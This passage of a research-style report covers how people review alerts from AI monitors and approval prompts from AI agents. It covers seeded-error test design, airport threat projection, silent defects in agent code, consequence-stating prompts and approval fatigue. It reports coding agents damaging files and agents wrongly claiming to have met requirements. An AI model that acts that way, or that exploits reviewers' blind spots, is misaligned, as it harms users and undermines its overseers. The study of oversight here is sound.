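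The formulas don't work for an individual reviewer who challenges none of the correct alerts. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of visual search experiments, uses a common correction that replaces 0% with 1/(2N) and 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases. With this correction, a reviewer who challenges none of 20 correct alerts would get an F of 2.5%.

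### How many errors to seed

To estimate a catch rate p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, the company needs about this many seeded errors:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

To estimate a catch rate of about 70% to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, the company needs 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.01, or 81, errors. If it wants a separate estimate for each type of error, it needs 81 of each.

Comparing two displays takes more. The number of seeded errors per version is about

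n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false finding to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The formula gives about 90 per version for a fall from 70% to 50%, and about 350 for a fall from 70% to 60%.

Ninety errors per version are enough to compare catch rates but not to measure d′ precisely. If each version in the worked example had 90 wrong and 90 correct alerts, the 95% interval for the change in c would run from about 0.1 to 0.8, so the company could be fairly confident that reviewers had become more reluctant. The interval for the change in d′ would run from a fall of 0.8 to a rise of 0.5, so the company could not rule out that the urgent label had also made reviewers considerably worse at recognising errors.

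These numbers assume that every result is independent, which is false if the same reviewer judges several cases. A careful reviewer catches most of her seeded errors and a careless one misses most of his, so ten results from one person contain less information than one result from each of ten people. To allow for this, the company multiplies the required number by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

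Here m is the number of seeded errors each reviewer sees, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two results from the same reviewer. ρ is zero if all reviewers are equally good and one if each catches either every error or none.

Existing experiments give an idea of how large ρ might be. In Layman and Roden's *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, the group that judged 25 true alerts each escalated 78% of them on average, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points between people. Chance alone would have produced about 8 points. The difference implies a ρ of about 0.18, and the figures for the other group imply nearly the same value. With a ρ of 0.18, detecting a fall from 70% to 50% would require:

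| Seeded errors per reviewer | Design effect | Seeded errors per version | Reviewers per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 | 1.72 | 155 | 31 |
| 10 | 2.62 | 236 | 24 |
| 25 | 5.32 | 479 | 20 |
| 100 | 18.82 | 1,694 | 17 |

Giving each reviewer more cases soon stops helping. The 81 errors needed to estimate a single catch rate rise to 212, from 22 reviewers, if each reviewer sees ten errors. Zhou's X-ray experiment was small for the same reason, even though each student judged hundreds of images.

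A company with three reviewers can measure how well they catch errors, but it can't assume that the next person it hires will do the same. If each reviewer works with both labels, the comparison needs fewer people, because differences in general carefulness affect both catch rates and largely cancel out.

A test can also reuse the same few cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients. That gives 100 scans, but the result could easily change with five different patients. A test in which 20 reviewers all judge the same five seeded errors would have the same problem.

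### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern known as the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of searches and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was higher by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average may be too high. However, the direction was consistent, and the shift did not differ reliably between novices and professionals.

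Reviewers will usually catch a larger share of errors in a test where half of the system's outputs are wrong than they do at work, if errors are rare there. For example, if their sensitivity (d′) stayed at 1.81 but their response criterion (c) rose from 0.38 to 1, their catch rate would fall from 70% to 46%.

Harmful sessions are rare, whether or not the invented monitor flags them, while false alerts make up 92% of its queue. A test with equal numbers of correct and false alerts would probably exaggerate how many correct alerts reviewers uphold at work and understate how many false ones they reject.

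Feedback also changes the size of the prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people were told after every search whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people classified items one at a time without feedback and became more willing to say yes as examples became rare. Reviewers who seldom learn whether they were right may therefore show a smaller prevalence effect than people in the laboratory, or none. A test is more realistic if reviewers get about as much feedback as they do at work.

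Keeping errors rare makes the test slow. If 2% of a reviewer's 60 daily cases are seeded errors, collecting 81 errors takes about 68 working days. At 10%, it takes 14 days, but she spends half an hour a day on fake cases. The company could compare displays with the faster test, then use the slower one to estimate the catch rate of the display it chooses.

Seeding also makes errors more common, which can improve the performance it is supposed to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter among similar shapes and added extra searches that always contained a target. In an experiment with 32 students and two target letters, the extra searches raised the share of searches with a target from 20% to 40%. Students then found 76% of the ordinary targets, compared with 68% without the extra searches. Eye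 tracking showed that they less often overlooked a target completely and looked first at shapes resembling the letter that appeared most often in the extra searches.

The benefit did not extend to other targets. In another of their experiments, students who got added searches with only one of the two letters became no better at finding the other. A company that seeds only false alerts should not expect its reviewers to become better at finding misses. Its catch rate for seeded errors may also overstate how often reviewers catch the kinds of errors it did not think to seed.

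It is less clear whether this method has drawbacks. False alarms stayed rare in the experiments by Becker and colleagues. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to improve the detection of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

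### Seeded threats at airport checkpoints

Many airports routinely use seeded cases. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. The screener presses a button if she suspects a prohibited item, and the system immediately shows whether the item was projected. If it was, she inspects the bag's image again with the projected item removed. The airport records her hits and misses, and in the European Union a screener whose score is too low must do extra training.

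In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these images, seen by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance.

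About 100 projected images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. With projections in 2.9% of bags, a screener has to inspect about 3,400 bags to see 100 images. Decisions about individual screeners require a reliability of at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 images, depending on the half-year. It took more images as scores rose, because screeners' scores differ little once most of them catch nearly everything. Buser and colleagues therefore advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

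Their reliability figures imply a ρ of about 0.01 to 0.02, far below the value for Layman and Roden's participants. Trained and certified screeners may differ less from one another, and the images varied a lot in difficulty. A company can't know its own ρ until it has some results, so a small pilot is worth running before the company decides how large the test will be.

The scores also predict performance with real objects. The airport ran nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags, and screeners found 79% of the items. Each additional standard deviation in a screener's projection score was associated with almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real objects, so a score of 90% does not mean a screener would find 90% of real weapons.

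Part of the gap comes from images that are too easy. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners with images from a working airport. In about one image in six, the projected item lay at an angle that did not fit the rest of the bag, which made it easier to find. They estimate that without this flaw the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Leaving out simple bags had a much larger effect, lowering the detection rate by about 10 percentage points. Seeded sessions in an alert queue can have both problems. They may contain an odd user name or an impossible date, or the harm in them may be more obvious than the harm that agents really do.

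The airport's data also do not show how often screeners stopped harmless bags. The system recorded only the total number of stops, including those for ordinary reasons such as a large bottle of water. A screener who became suspicious of everything would get a higher score, and nobody could calculate her d′ or c. Some airports that screen checked luggage avoid this problem by inserting complete images of bags, both with and without threats. The person at the screen has no physical bag to compare with the image, and the airport can remove unrealistic images in advance. The same approach suits an alert queue, where the company can insert whole sessions.

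Projected threats also do not test whether screeners notice an error by an automated aid. The machines in the study by Buser and colleagues had no explosives detector, so screeners had no automated judgement to overrule. An airport that uses a detector could test this by projecting some weapons that the detector leaves unmarked, and others into bags where the detector has framed a harmless item.

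### Signs that a study does not test error detection

Many studies of alert displays don't measure whether reviewers catch errors, and a few checks are usually enough to tell which ones do. One check is whether the study's task has a known right answer. Du, Liu and Xian's grading experiment had none, so it could not show whether anyone caught or missed an error.

Some studies ask people only how much they trust the system. In the airport experiment by Huegli and colleagues, average trust did not differ significantly between the three groups (2.86 to 3.04 on a seven-point scale), although the groups that saw miscues missed more knives. Trust among the physicians also changed little, from 3.40 to 3.03, while the AI went from 90% right to always wrong. Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that it had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly.

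Imbert and colleagues' experiment with air traffic notifications measured how quickly people responded to alerts that were all correct. A study like this can't test whether people catch errors, because someone who obeyed every alert without thinking would get a perfect score.

The opposite design, in which every score is wrong, has a weakness too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score if they believed it came from an AI. Because none of the scores were accurate, the experiment can't show whether the AI label made errors harder to notice or made teachers less willing to change any score.

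Finally, a study needs people who do the task unaided. In the heart-sound experiment, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Harder recordings probably don't explain the drop, because participants who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation did about equally well in every block on those first answers. In the last three blocks, people with the AI's help were more accurate than the AI alone but less accurate than unaided people. Schlicker and colleagues point out that whether the oversight succeeded depends on which of these comparisons is the standard, so a company has to choose its standard before it runs the test.

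## Reviewing alerts from AI monitors

When the reviewer at the invented company opens a "high" alert, she sees the monitor's score and severity label, and often a paragraph in which a language model describes what the agent did. The record of the session appears below that. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that a coding agent may carry out hundreds of file operations and commands on one task. The record may also include the agent's notes on its own reasoning.

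*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mostly based at Microsoft, describes the activity display in Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user. The display lists the agent's plan, every action it takes and a summary of each group of actions, next to screenshots of the pages it visits. People who tried it found this record long and repetitive.

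Many people also answer approval prompts, in which an agent stops before an action and asks for permission. Each prompt is an alert about a single action, and the person answering it often gave the agent its task.

### How a session record differs from a gauge or an X-ray

Checking a session is slow compared with the checks in the chemical-plant experiments or airport screening. In the chemical-plant experiments, participants could find out whether a container was faulty by opening a picture, which took about eight seconds. Airport screeners had up to 15 seconds for each bag. People who judged Magentic-UI's finished work took just under four minutes per task and were still wrong about a quarter of the time.

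A session log can also repeat the agent's mistake. In one test of Magentic-UI, a participant added two side dishes to a pizza order. The log recorded three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the browser view in the same interface showed only two.

Reviewers may also disagree about the right answer. Unlike checking a bag for a knife, judging whether an agent should install a software package without asking depends partly on how much risk a company accepts. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, collected 125 possible actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Three raters labelled each action as safe, needing approval or one to block. Their kappa (κ), a measure of agreement, was 0.52, which is usually considered moderate.

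κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two raters would agree on 40% of the actions by chance, a κ of 0.52 would mean they agreed on about 71%.

A language model played all three raters: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one who was strict about compliance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. This shows that raters with different tolerance for risk can label the same action differently. Some of the disagreement comes from the instructions to play different characters, so it doesn't show how often human reviewers would agree.

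This disagreement makes a catch rate harder to measure. If experienced staff can't agree whether a session was harmful, the company can't fairly count a reviewer's decision about it as an error. The company can restrict its seeded errors to cases that several people independently judged the same way, but the catch rate would then be a poor measure of how reviewers handle disputed cases, which may take up much of their day.

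### Defects that passed every check

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether programmers notice a coding agent's mistakes when nothing points them out. Each of the 36 participants used an agent to write six short Python functions. Each function had to pass automatic checks before the participant could submit it.

In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained an error that made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, it contained a "silent defect", which broke one of the written requirements but did not make the checks fail. The checks therefore worked like a binary alarm, and each silent defect was a miss. The experimenters had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

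Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a manager could not have used it to choose which work needed a second look. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although part of the extra time must have gone on the repair.

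Most participants who missed a defect had made some effort to check the code:

| How far participants got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects without going through all of these stages. The largest drop was between the first two rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might not have exposed this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero.

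In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise what it meant, much like the users of simulated process plants who looked at readings without taking them in. An activity log would have shown 65 of the 71 pieces of code as checked.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect on the fix rate. Success rates for individual defects ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

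After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They did extra checks equally often before and after the feedback, but the later checks more often tested something relevant, and participants interpreted the results better. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because every participant got the feedback.

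Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 that had a correct task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful for a short time. They call this evidence suggestive because the 11 cases came from six people.

Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in each set of three tasks. If the extra care had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, not dropped to 9%. Chance could easily account for much of that drop, so a company can't safely assume from this result that one obvious error in the queue will keep its reviewers alert, or that one correct case will make them careless.

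### Green ticks and greater confidence

A display can be easier to use without helping people catch more errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first watched 12 people use Magentic-UI's ordinary display. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a young person and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

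The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. People identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. But the flowchart may also have contributed, because it draws attention to the agent's process, and people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable.

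The final display combined the list of requirements with the full record. It marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if its status was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement took the person to the relevant text or screenshot. Another 12 people, all employees of a large technology company, judged four finished tasks with this display and four with a version of the old one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

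| | Old display | New display | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Average time to judge a wrong answer correctly | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The effect size g is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. The 95% interval for the time saved runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may have been no real saving. The interval for confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which only just excludes zero.

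The averages imply that people in this sample caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display because people rejected two fewer correct answers. The new display also left them more confident about the 11 wrong answers they missed.

The ticks may have contributed to this confidence, since Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that a visible set of green ticks could make people surer of an answer. The researchers added the ticks by hand, based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick. But the new display also had links, highlights and a list of assumptions, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the colours.

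### Approval prompts that state the consequence

An approval prompt can be accurate and still omit what the reviewer needs to judge the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a person who sees only the request can't tell that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows several steps earlier.

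Hossain and colleagues tested four prompts with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each prompt. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
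| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the auditor example, according to the last prompt, the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and the proposed action would send that file to the approved auditor. The prompt highlighted the earlier steps that supported this statement. It did not label the proposed action a violation, so the person still had to compare the action with the original instruction.

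Most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from giving people more evidence. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjustment for differences such as the type of task, people who saw the statement approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than those who saw the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The statement gave no advantage when a violation depended on a chain of steps, with each group approving 7 of 30 such requests.

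People also became more willing to refuse requests. If refusals count as challenges, d′ (how well people told unsafe requests from safe ones) rose from about 1.26 with the short description to 1.77 with the consequence statement, while c (their reluctance to refuse) fell from 0.75 to 0.19. If only c had changed, unsafe approvals would still have fallen from 55% to about 33%. Much of the improvement may therefore reflect greater suspicion, which was useful in this experiment because half the requests were unsafe.

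At work, unsafe requests are probably much rarer. If one request in 100 were unsafe and people behaved as they did with the consequence statement, they would refuse about 8 unsafe requests and 140 legitimate ones in every 1,000 requests. Research on the prevalence effect suggests that they would probably soon start approving more requests of both kinds.

The consequence statements in this experiment were always correct. Hossain and colleagues warn that an incorrect but confident statement could itself cause automation bias, and they call for an experiment with deliberately wrong or incomplete statements. The concern is realistic because, in a separate test, their own monitor missed 7 of 120 violations and its results were inconclusive for another 6. Links to the evidence can help reviewers discover a wrong statement, but only if reviewers open them.

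The researchers also tested the monitor without a reviewer. When it blocked every action that it classified as unsafe or could not assess, runs with an unauthorised effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. When the monitor had incomplete records, however, completion of harmless work fell to 77%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the undecided cases to a person with a note of the missing evidence. Reviewers would then have fewer but harder cases.

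### Approval fatigue

People who answer many approval prompts may stop reading them closely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call this approval fatigue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that it is part of a wider problem, which is that people have to supervise an agent while using it for their own work.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, and some respondents may not have noticed a change in their habits.

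Some of this behaviour is sensible. About 77% of respondents looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Checking a request to delete a file more carefully than a request to read one directs attention to where a mistake would do more harm.

For the same reason, a high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, approve 93% of its permission prompts. If 95% of the requests were harmless, approving 93% could reflect careful review. To detect fatigue, a company would need to know how often people approve harmful requests, and whether that share rises as they answer more prompts.

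Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026, and sorted them by cause with help from an AI agent. Problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, which some call "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval prompt had not told users enough to make a good decision. For example, a prompt may show a command that runs a script without saying what the script will do to the user's files.

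People rarely publish a report when a prompt works, so these figures are not failure rates, but they point to two problems that need different remedies. Showing users the effect of a command could help those who read prompts, but not those who have turned them off.

Showing people fewer prompts might help them notice errors. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them at the end of the task. It interrupts the user only about access that can't be undone, such as reading a password. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, they left it for the user to find in the final review, and a person who is tired of prompts may also skim a long list of changes.

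People can also set rules in advance, but that doesn't necessarily help. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants' own rules blocked fewer overreaching actions than reviewing each action or leaving the review to an AI model did. Participants set most rules to "ask", which meant they still had to decide when the agent tried to act. They then explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

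Experienced developers have found their own ways to save effort when overseeing AI agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran, and those who looked at its logs usually skimmed them. When they reviewed finished work, they often treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. The silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* were the kind of error that developers can miss when they rely on passing tests.

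Some of the developers were much stricter with code that mattered. One read and approved every line of it, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. The developers interviewed were mainly heavy users in well-resourced organisations. Coding agents have changed since the interviews, so the habits may be different now.

If fatigue is strong enough, sending more cases to reviewers can make a system less safe. Turan simulated a reviewer who made no mistakes in the first 50 reviews, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent 72% of actions for review, 22% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 39% when it sent all of them. This result follows from the assumed rate of decline, which Turan did not measure in people.

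Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people who hand more of their work to agents gradually lose the skills needed to check it. Much of their evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* who used agents more were no worse at finding silent defects, but a single session is a poor test of whether skills fade over months or years.

### What Article 14 asks of reviewers

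Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, people who oversee these systems must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the outputs and intervene. They must also be able to override, reverse or disregard those outputs.

Awareness of automation bias is the easiest of these abilities to provide and probably the least effective alone. In the cell-classification experiment, people warned that the AI could be wrong made almost as many errors as those who weren't. The other abilities depend on the display and the reviewer's workload. A reviewer can't interpret an output without access to the evidence behind it, and has little real power to override one if the queue allows 30 seconds for a check that takes five minutes.

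Article 14 applies to systems that count as high-risk under the Act, such as many used in hiring, so an AI monitor is not covered just because it watches an AI agent. A company whose agents only tidy its own code may not be covered. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the high-risk duties had been postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028.

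### Which earlier findings carry over

Participants in these experiments checked an agent's finished work or answered its approval prompts. None of the experiments varied the colour of severity labels or the position of alerts in an AI monitor's queue. Claims about how those features affect reviewers of AI sessions are therefore inferences from other kinds of work, and some are much safer than others.

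| Earlier finding | Transfer to AI monitors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most alerts about rare events are false | Good | It follows from the base rate, whatever the alerts are about |
| Random samples reveal harm in low-ranked cases | Good | The arithmetic is the same if reviewers can recognise the harm |
| People overlook problems that the automation did not flag | Good | Programmers left 61% of silent defects unfixed |
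| Reviewers find fewer errors late in a list | Fair | The evidence comes from people reading code, which resembles a session record |
| A compelling cue leads people to accept a wrong answer | Fair | Green ticks came with more confidence, but people caught as many errors as before |
| Access to raw data stops people ignoring alerts | Poor | The data in the chemical plant took seconds to read and were conclusive |
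| Frequent false alerts do not slow air traffic controllers | Poor | Controllers also watch the traffic, while a queue reviewer may see only alerts |
| Movement makes people notice an alert | Poor | A reviewer working through a queue is already looking at it |

Three alert levels should save busy reviewers time here too, as they did in the container experiment. The argument for a strict threshold probably doesn't apply, because harmful sessions are far rarer than faulty containers were in that experiment, and missing one may have far worse consequences.

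The effect of red severity labels is the hardest to judge. The teachers who saw red sentences in an AI-detection report gave lower marks, which suggests that red could make a harmless session look worse. Their task resembled reviewing a session, since they read a long text after seeing an automated score and had no clear right answer. But each teacher judged one paper and had no chance to learn how often the detector was wrong, whereas a monitor's reviewer may open dozens of red alerts a day.

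The label on a low-ranked session could matter more than the label on a high-ranked one. A reviewer who opens a red alert has the record in front of her and a reason to read it. If she opens a session that is marked grey and summarised as routine, the colour and the summary both suggest that there is nothing to find. The programmers who missed silent defects were in a similar position, because the checks had passed and the agent had apparently finished the job. However, they could test the code against written requirements, whereas someone reviewing another person's session may first have to work out what the agent was supposed to do.
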